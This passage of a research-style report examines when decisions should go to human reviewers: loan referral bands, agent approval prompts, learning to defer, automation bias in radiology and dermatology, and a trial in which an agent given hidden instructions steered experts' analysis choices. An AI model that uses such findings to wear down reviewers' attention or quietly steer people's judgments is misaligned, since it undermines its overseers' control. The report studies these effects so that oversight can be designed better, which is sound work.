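| 0.9 | $900 | 0.09 to 0.10 | $1 |
| 0.95 | $1,400 | none | −$25 |

The band has hardly changed halfway to complete deference, although the saving has fallen by more than half. The band then shrinks rapidly, and above r = 0.902 no application is worth referring.

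A bank can therefore lose money by adding a reviewer who usually defers to the model. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 applicants with p = 0.2 and defers 90 percent of the time. She judges 100 cases independently and saves $400 in each, for a total of $40,000. Her reviews cost $50,000, so the bank loses $10,000. Hiring a second officer who defers as often would repeat that loss. If the first officer judged another 100 cases independently, the benefit would double at no extra review cost.

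How often officers agree with the tool does not show how often they defer to it. If p = 0.05, the tool approves and 95 percent of these borrowers repay, so an officer with perfect foresight would agree with the tool 95 percent of the time. The bank could estimate r by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and measuring how often officers follow a recommendation it has reversed.

The formula also assumes that an officer is equally likely to copy the tool whether it is right or wrong. Her review can be far more useful than her average copying rate suggests if she accepts the tool's answer on obvious files and studies the suspicious ones, or less useful if she defers most when its output looks confident but is wrong.

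### When an approval prompt pays

An approval prompt is a referral for a single action, and a similar rule applies to it. Let q be the chance that the action would do harm, d the catch rate (the chance that the user notices the harm and refuses), L the loss she prevents, and t the cost of her time. The prompt is worth

q × d × L − t.

With L = $2,000, d = 0.5 and t = $2, prompts break even when one action in 500 is harmful.

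| Chance of harm q | Expected loss prevented | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $50.00 | +$48.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $10.00 | +$8.00 |
| 1 in 500 | $2.00 | $0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.20 | −$1.80 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $0.02 | −$1.98 |

These values are calculated for each prompt in isolation, but the catch rate probably falls as the number of prompts grows. An agent might take 200 actions a day, of which ten are risky (q = 0.02) and the rest are nearly harmless (q = 0.0001). If the user must approve all 200 and catches only 10 percent of the harmful ones, she prevents about $44 of losses for $400 of her time. If she sees only the ten risky actions and catches 60 percent of the harmful ones, she prevents $240 of losses for $20. The extra 190 prompts cost $380 of her time and, by wearing down her attention, reduce the losses she prevents by about $196.

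Designers can work on each part of the formula. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them, both of which affect L. Fixed rules block or allow some actions, and only the rest go to a person. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends replacing a generic "are you sure" with a confirmation request that names the specific action and its key details. This should raise d. It also recommends that company policy define what counts as high impact, so that the model does not have to infer this from the wording of a request.

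The time cost t has several parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the interruption, the time needed to answer and the delay while the agent waits. In its setting, several agents share one person and can either ask her for missing information or search for it themselves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.25. After two failures, the next search succeeds with probability 0.10, because the answer is less likely to be in the records, and asking becomes more attractive.

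When an agent should ask a person depends on its other work as well as its uncertainty. An agent with other tasks can be better off asking early, since it can work on them while it waits. Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking based on each task separately gives the best order for answering questions. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

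A cruder remedy is to cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. A limit of one to three questions cut the burden on users' attention by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the task reward they earned without a limit. The burden measure counts each question and adds a penalty if it is hard to read or not worth asking. The cap didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required, so the results offer little evidence about how many safety approvals a designer can remove.

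Some permissions should not depend on expected cost. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent weighs the costs and benefits of staying silent, asking, assisting or acting. If it does not know whether it has authorisation to act outside its own system, it is not allowed to do so, but it can ask for authorisation.

### Training the tool and the referral rule together

A lender can apply Chow's rule to a model it has already built. In learning to defer, developers train the model and the referral rule together, using past cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that this method, unlike plain abstention, explicitly models the performance of the expert who receives the case.

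Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the method from Chow through Madras and colleagues (2018) to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). For a case x, let s(x) be 1 if the system refers it and 0 if the model decides. Training aims to minimise the average of

(1 − s(x)) × [model is wrong] + s(x) × [person is wrong],

where each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The best rule refers a case if the person's chance of getting it right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer.

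Developers cannot train a model directly on a count of errors, since small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute with the same best solution. The model scores every possible answer and the option to refer the case, so the lender's model would score "will repay", "will default" and "refer". Training on each case raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "refer" if the officer was right. Once trained, the model chooses the option with the highest score.

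Joint training helps most when the model can't handle every kind of case well, because it can then improve on the cases the officer finds hard and leave her the ones she handles well. But the objective gives defaults and wrong refusals equal weight and omits the officer's time, so a lender would have to add the cost of each error and of her time. A bank that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) develops rules for adding referral to a model that is already trained, and shows that one of them is equivalent to Chow's rule.

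### A referral band measured in an experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured more directly how often people were right at each level of the AI's stated probability in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people online to each judge 30 statements as true or false. The participants could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024.

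People did better than the AI when its probability that a statement was true was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. Outside that band, they would have done better by following the AI. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the cases outside the band and referred the rest to people. Accuracy was 74.9 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone and 72.3 percent when people decided every case with the AI's probability shown to them.

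Showing people the AI's probability on the referred statements made almost no difference. A similar policy that hid it reached 74.7 percent. If lending resembles fact-checking in this respect, a bank that worries about reviewers deferring to the tool could hide its recommendation on referred files and lose very little.

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of using a better model. With GPT-4o, the best policy refers 45.5 percent of statements to a person and is 2.3 percentage points more accurate than full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, it refers 13.9 percent and gains 0.4 points. That is one extra correct answer for every 20 statements referred with GPT-4o and every 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants spent an average of 47 seconds per statement, so the human time needed for each extra correct answer rises from about 16 minutes to 27.

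Agarwal and colleagues assign no cost to this time. Most of the statements that still go to people under the newer model lie near the edge of the band, where a person adds least, so even a small review cost would take many of them out of human review. Their estimate also assumes that people respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's.

### How much review a quality target requires

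A manager may start from a target instead of from individual cases. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, looks for the least oversight that lets a system of AI models and reviewers meet a required quality. Let s be the share of outputs that the AI gets right by itself, d the reviewer's catch rate and k the share of outputs she reviews. If she corrects every error she catches, the delivered quality is s + (1 − s)·d·k. To reach a target m, she must review a share of at least

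k = (m − s) / ((1 − s)·d).

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 55 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in the outputs she reviews. To reach the target of 80 percent accuracy, she has to review 0.25/0.2925, or about 85 percent, of the outputs.

Deference makes this requirement much harder to meet. If the reviewer copies the AI a fifth of the time, her catch rate falls from 0.65 to 0.52 and the required share rises to 107 percent, which is impossible. In this example, review cannot meet the target once she defers more than about 15 percent of the time. Azevedo advises against delegating the task in such cases until the organisation has a better agent, better review or smaller subtasks.

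Azevedo also describes a problem he calls masking. An AI that is right 67 percent of the time appears to be right 90 percent of the time if a reviewer corrects 70 percent of its errors. A manager who sees only the corrected results may conclude that the AI needs less review, and quality will drop when she reduces it. Azevedo therefore recommends recording quality before and after correction. For the lender, that means saving the tool's proposal before the officer changes it.

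Azevedo also uses the model to estimate how long a system can run before someone must intervene. He takes the highest quality the system can sustain, subtracts the target quality and a penalty for complicated workflows, and divides the result by the rate at which quality declines. For a partly reconstructed software workflow, this gives (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046)/0.012, or about 5.3 time units. In his simulations, such estimates were about 20 percent too high.

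His rule for distributing work is less convincing. It allocates the largest share of work delegated under oversight to tasks on which the AI succeeds about 75 percent of the time, and a smaller share to tasks on which the AI almost never fails. This follows from a cost measure borrowed from information geometry, under which overseeing an AI that is right 99 percent of the time costs over four times as much as overseeing one that is right 75 percent of the time. Few managers would recognise this pattern in their review costs. The tests are simulations built on the model's assumptions, including a fixed catch rate and outcomes that are either right or wrong.

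### Where the assumptions fail

The referral band depends on an accurate probability p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Suppose an applicant's true default risk is 0.06. Approving him has an expected cost of $600, so the lender should refer him. If the tool estimates his risk at 0.03, it approves him without human review.

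A lender with many past outcomes can calibrate its tool, which means adjusting its probabilities to match actual default rates, but that doesn't help much with unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. The referral band catches an applicant whose file has evidence both for and against repayment. But a model may give a confident probability for a type of business that was missing from its training data, so the lender needs a separate check for novel cases.

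Calibration is even harder with generative models. A credit memo may contain no probability, and a stated one may be unreliable. In fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues got 73.3 percent accuracy from GPT-4o when they used the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5 percent when they asked it to state a probability. Newer reasoning models do not readily provide word probabilities, so a bank would have to rely on stated ones. It could calibrate those against past outcomes, but large business loans are few and differ greatly from one another.

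The reviewer's error cost also varies from case to case. Agarwal and colleagues found signs that statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. A bank should therefore measure its officers' errors on the files it refers to them, since an average over all files would understate those errors.

People also become less accurate as they work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If fatigue raised a loan officer's error cost from $400 to $600, her referral band would shrink to between 0.065 and 0.35. Each referral can reduce the value of later ones, and a rule applied to one case at a time doesn't account for this.

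Two recent methods try to account for changes in a person's accuracy over time. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model accuracy as rising during a warm-up and falling as referrals accumulate. Their system learns when to refer cases to the person, given their limited attention, and it was more accurate than earlier methods when the same share of cases was automated. Mou and colleagues instead include the time and the person's recent record in the referral rule. For an image labeller whose accuracy fell sharply, this raised the combined accuracy from 90.4 to about 93.8 percent. The experts in both studies were largely simulated, although Mou and colleagues found similar gains when they replayed real labellers' answers.

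These methods can reduce oversight without anyone intending it. When the system estimates that the officer is tired, it decides more cases itself, including those it gets wrong. It also measures her accuracy only on referred cases, so it may not detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest referring a few cases just to check, and warn that employers could use the records to monitor staff.

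Referral also helps only if the officer knows something the tool doesn't. Otherwise she can't do better than a(p), however carefully she works, and the lender loses the $50. To reach an error cost of $400, she needs information that the probability leaves out, perhaps from phoning the applicant's largest customer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) centers its model on the overlap between human and AI information. It considers people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though it rests partly on facts they already have. An officer who reads a worrying account statement and then a memo based on the same statement may count it twice.

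When a generative model reads the entire file, the officer has less information about the applicant that the model lacks. But an agent's user often has preferences that no record contains, so asking her about them can still be worthwhile even if the agent is better than she is at the work.

The error costs are partly a choice. The lender's $1,000 for a wrong refusal covers its lost profit but not the harm to the applicant. If managers counted some of that harm and set the cost at $3,000, the approval threshold would rise from 0.09 to 0.23 and the referral band would widen to run from 0.045 to 0.85. Many institutions have never agreed on such figures. Liu and colleagues describe research on housing vouchers that found priority categories based on a mix of local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, with no formally specified outcome to optimise.

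Finally, somebody must be able to tell which decisions were wrong. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Errors can be hard to identify even in fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. A credit memo or an agent's plan may have several acceptable versions, so a reviewer's change is not necessarily a correction.

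The referral rule can't sort applications until someone has made value judgments, such as how to weigh a lost customer against a default. Neither the rule nor later outcomes provide a way to check those judgments. If the managers raise the cost of a wrong refusal to $3,000, no later default or repayment will show whether they were right.

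## Experiments with scores and predictions as advice

Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas for almost a century to find out when a person can improve on a tool's answer. In later experiments, they gave experts the tool's answer as advice and recorded what the experts did with it.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928, the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists predicted the outcomes by judgment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at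 predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or table. He called a prediction "clinical" if a person weighed the evidence in her head and "statistical" if a formula or table combined it. In every study, the statistical predictions were at least as accurate as the experts', even though the experts often had extra information. In one, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after reading their files and interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude test score and high-school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

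Grove later looked for every study since the 1920s that compared formulas with expert judgement on health or human behaviour, and found 136. He counted a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), reports an average advantage of about 10 percent for formulas. The eight exceptions had no field or profession in common, and experienced experts did little better against the formula than beginners.

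Formulas still need people to supply some of their inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a researcher built a scale from 30 ratings, many of them impressions psychiatrists ordinarily form in their work. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted about 81 percent of outcomes correctly, and the psychiatric staff about 45 percent. People seem to be useful observers but much less good at combining what they observe. A lender could have an officer rate the quality of a business's management and use a formula to set how much the rating counts.

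Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. A loan officer is in the same position if she hears that an applicant's only large customer went bankrupt this morning.

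People can mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg exceptions. When a prediction is a plain yes or no, an override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. For example, a formula might be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a loan officer might override it 60 times. If 25 of her overrides correct real errors, she has found over four times as many errors as she would by picking cases at random. But she has also spoiled 35 correct answers, so the bank ends up with 890 correct decisions instead of the 900 it would have had without her overrides.

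In most of the 136 studies, the experts had facts that the formula lacked, yet they rarely outperformed it. That suggests decisive facts were scarce or hard to recognise. But these studies mainly compared experts with formulas. Grove and Meehl dismiss the reply that professionals "use both", because when a formula would admit a dental student and the committee would reject him, someone has to choose which to follow. A person who sees the formula's answer could, in principle, follow it except when she knows a decisive fact that it lacks, such as a broken leg. Experiments that present the formula's answer as advice can test whether people do this.

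### When the tool proposes the choice

The form of the advice also affects how well people perform. Onnasch and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, mostly of experiments with students, that ranked automation by degree. The degree is higher when a tool takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation, and their workload fell, though less clearly. When the automation failed, however, people who had used more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well.

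These losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting a decision, plausibly because analysis still leaves the person with a decision to make. A loan officer who sees "default risk 30 percent" must still consider the size of the loan and how much the bank could lose. If the screen shows "refuse" instead, she can finish the file without forming her own view, and she will be less prepared to decide without the system when the data feed breaks.

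Stopping at analysis involves a trade-off, so the result doesn't show that designers should do it. A bank that does gives up some routine performance in return for better performance on rare bad days.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss something the system failed to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of this bias from Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the profession's standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

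| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this drop is unavoidable, because anyone who uses advice will do worse on the cases where it is wrong, and it is reasonable to give some weight to a tool that has just been right ten times in a row. The comparison also mixes the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. But the very experienced radiologists had good grounds in the image for rejecting a wrong suggestion, and they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

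### Neglecting good advice

Radiologists made a different mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. The four conditions were the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's history, and with both.

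The AI, trained on more than 220,000 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. It could not use the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

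No definitive test exists for most such findings, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient and treated their average opinion as the right answer. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with that average. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer, including one that kept only the cases on which the specialists' view was clear.

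Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so comparing separate groups would have required a very large sample. Instead, most participants read 60 patient cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

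On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient with the abnormality above one without it, was 0.85. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4 percent longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

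The flat average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when it was uncertain. Someone who combines information correctly should never expect to do worse for having more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists were combining it. They used the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

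The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Correct reasoning has b = d = 1. The researchers define automation bias as b > d, meaning too much weight on the AI relative to one's own reading, and automation neglect as b < d, meaning too little. They estimated b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 8. The new odds are 2 to 1, so she should raise her estimate to 67 percent. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to about 34 percent.

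Neglect alone would make the AI less useful than it could be, but never harmful. The harm comes from double counting. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, but in the best-fitting model, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose the AI's prediction reflects a shadow the radiologist also noticed, but is lower than such a shadow would normally produce. Given what she already knows, the prediction should perhaps multiply her odds by 0.8 and lower her estimate to 17 percent. Instead, she treats it as new supporting evidence and still raises her estimate to 34 percent.

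The researchers sorted the readings by how double counting would affect a radiologist's assessment. In about 25 percent of them, it would move her assessment in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced her average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 52 percent, it could move her assessment too far in the right direction, and her average error rose by 0.032. In the other 22.5 percent, it would move her assessment in the wrong direction, and her average error rose by 0.042. Weighted by those shares, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

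The same pattern explains why Agarwal and colleagues would usually give a case to either the AI or the radiologist, but not both. The AI's advice helps most when the AI is confident, but in those cases the AI does even better alone. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction.

They quantify this for cloudy areas in the lungs, pricing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases involving a radiologist rises to 51 percent, and in most of those she should work without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. The recommendation therefore depends on a human error that training might reduce. The participants had instructions and fifty example cases, but had not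 used this tool for long.

The proposal conflicts with current practice, in which regulators mostly approve medical AI as support for a doctor. Its calculation also simplifies the problem by considering one abnormality at a time, although an X-ray can show several, and by assuming that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment even if they received only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. A newer system that could use the patient's history would remove some of the radiologist's advantage.

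Radiologists followed bad advice in the mammogram experiment, where they saw a proposed rating. They underused good advice in the chest X-ray experiment, where they saw a probability and had to reach the verdict themselves. Given Onnasch and colleagues' boundary between analysing and selecting, we would expect more deference to the proposed rating. But the experiments also differed in the kind of image, the tool's early record and how they measured reliance, so the format of the advice may not explain the different results.

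### Adding explanations

An obvious remedy is to give people reasons, so that they can tell good advice from bad. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with 623 lay people, who judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI was right about ten of them.

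One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. With AI help of some kind, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles.

| What the AI showed | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
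|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The explanations rarely described made-up features. More often, they cited a real criterion, such as an irregular border, that was only partly visible in the picture. Lay readers can't easily dispute such an explanation.

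These figures also show why the explanations raised average accuracy. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. They would therefore raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58 percent of the time, if people reacted to it in the same way. But that average counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, so someone who cares mainly about missed cancers would need separate figures for the two kinds of error.

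The study also included 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming the disease in a picture without two options to choose from. Unaided, their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time, and AI advice raised this by more than 20 points overall. The doctors gained 25.8 points from the bare prediction and 17.7 from the written explanation. Zewe writes in the MIT news report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that doctors did best with the prediction alone, but the difference is not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

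Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice hardly affected the doctors, and attribute this to their expertise. The low starting point may be a simpler explanation, because a doctor who would have got about one picture in nine right has little accuracy to lose. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Written explanations did have one benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

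Explanations can also help specialists. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* that explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over plain AI advice, averaged across melanomas and harmless lesions. Explanations seem most useful to readers who could have written them themselves. The reasons in a credit memo are therefore a poor safeguard for the loan officer on the files she understands least.

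### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people record their own answer first. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants judge each picture before seeing the AI's suggestion. The other half judged it with the suggestion on screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy was the same in both orders, for lay people and for doctors.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that people decide before seeing the AI's answer, because more participants were "deferential" when the AI came first. They call participants deferential if they got no picture right when the AI was wrong. The share was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and 19 points higher among doctors who read written explanations. But each doctor saw only two or three pictures that the AI got wrong, so a doctor who ignored the AI completely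 and was right 11.5 percent of the time would still be labeled deferential about three times in four. The measure is more informative for lay people, who were usually right without help.

Deciding first also doesn't solve the harder problem of combining one's own judgment with the advice. The estimates of neglect and double counting in the chest X-ray experiment come partly from radiologists who had assessed every patient without the AI before assessing them again with it. They had already formed an independent judgment and still combined it badly with the advice.

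Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a simple statistical model, instead of the radiologist, combined each radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's. The combined probabilities scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. In the 1941 electroshock study, too, people made the observations and a scale added them up. Combining the probabilities this way works only if the radiologist records her judgment before she sees the AI's, which is a stronger reason for deciding first than any improvement in her own final answer.

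The lender would have to pay for a full review of every file it handled this way. Officers who knew that a formula would give their opinion only partial weight might also exaggerate it, saying 90 percent when they believed 70. Agarwal and colleagues mention this strategic reporting but leave it to future research.

### Rare errors, stakes and habit

Researchers can score these experiments only if they know the correct answers, and can finish them in reasonable time only if the tool errs often. If a tool were wrong once in 500 cases, about nine out of ten participants in a 50-case session would never see it fail. Dratsch and colleagues therefore made 12 of their last 40 suggestions wrong, and the AI in the lay skin study was wrong on two of 12 pictures. People may become more suspicious of a tool that fails this often, so laboratory results could understate how far they would follow one that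 almost never fails.

The chest X-ray results reduce the worry that participants made little effort. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But a bonus is a weak substitute for the risk of a lawsuit or a patient's death. Fear of either could make a doctor check more carefully, or make her reluctant to contradict a tool her hospital has approved.

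Participants also had few chances to discover a broken leg. The doctors in the skin study worked from pictures and could not examine the patient or ask how long the rash had been there. In a clinic they could do both, and could order a test or see the patient again in a week, so they may contribute more there than the study suggests. A loan officer can likewise phone the applicant, while a participant in an experiment has only the file.

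None of these sessions lasted long enough for habits to form. A radiologist who reads with the same AI every day may learn which of its predictions to distrust, or may gradually stop looking closely at the images it calls normal. What she learns will depend on whether anyone tells her how her cases turned out. Agarwal and colleagues call for longer studies of training and experience, and note that a hospital's guidelines, its feedback to doctors and liability rules could all change how doctors use the advice.

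## Experiments with generative models and agents

Most of the tools in the earlier experiments gave advice on one case at a time, and the researchers could compare that advice with a right answer. Generative models and agents can affect more of a decision. Controlled experiments with them now cover three decision levels: the method, the verdict on one case and the single action.

### An agent with a preferred method

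*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether experts still choose the method when an agent does the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), by the same researchers, starts from the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The trial's 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of an intervention.

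Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative had subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent but had not defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions the analysts faced, each with two defensible options.

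| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Compare enrolled farms with the others, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
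| Recommendation | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. A coin flip set which option the agent favoured, so without any influence they would have matched it 50 percent of the time. An option was 72 percentage points more common among analysts whose agent favoured it than among those whose agent favoured its rival. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way whatever the agent recommended,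 and about half of those matched the recommendation by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. An agent that favoured rolling out the service raised the share of analysts who recommended it by 17 percentage points, but if there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also raised the share of analysts who recommended a policy that did not fit their own estimate by 23 points, though this result was even less certain (p = 0.110).

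This could suggest that experts guard the recommendation more carefully than the method, but the choice of method often predicted the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation from the four coin flips about method alone. They got 82 percent of the roll-out-or-discontinue recommendations right, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A simple explanation is that different measures can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If yield per hectare rises by 6 percent but yield per unit of cost rises by only 2 percent, a threshold of 3 to 4 percent makes the recommendation depend largely on which measure is chosen.

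A loan officer could be in the same position. If an agent has chosen which years of accounts to average and how to value the collateral, she may weigh its figures independently and still reach the decision those choices made likely.

### What the analysts noticed

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article on the trial, reports that in 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may therefore have had no opinion of their own when they learned the agent's preference. The agent did not deceive anyone, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

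Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent favoured the other, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. The estimate probably comes from a few dozen decisions, since the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. Even so, it is evidence against the hope that people will keep to their own judgment if they form it before seeing the advice.

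After the task, most analysts accurately recalled their decisions, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. KIberblick also reports that no analyst suspected that someone had set the agent's position, and that those who followed it every time were as confident as the rest.

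The 15 percent figure is easy to over-interpret. People who must justify a method normally give reasons for it, and may not name the colleague who first suggested those reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing or simply went along with it. Either way, an employer who reads the written justification learns little about where the choice came from. Turner likewise concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals little, and wants analysts to be able to explain how their results would change under alternative methods.

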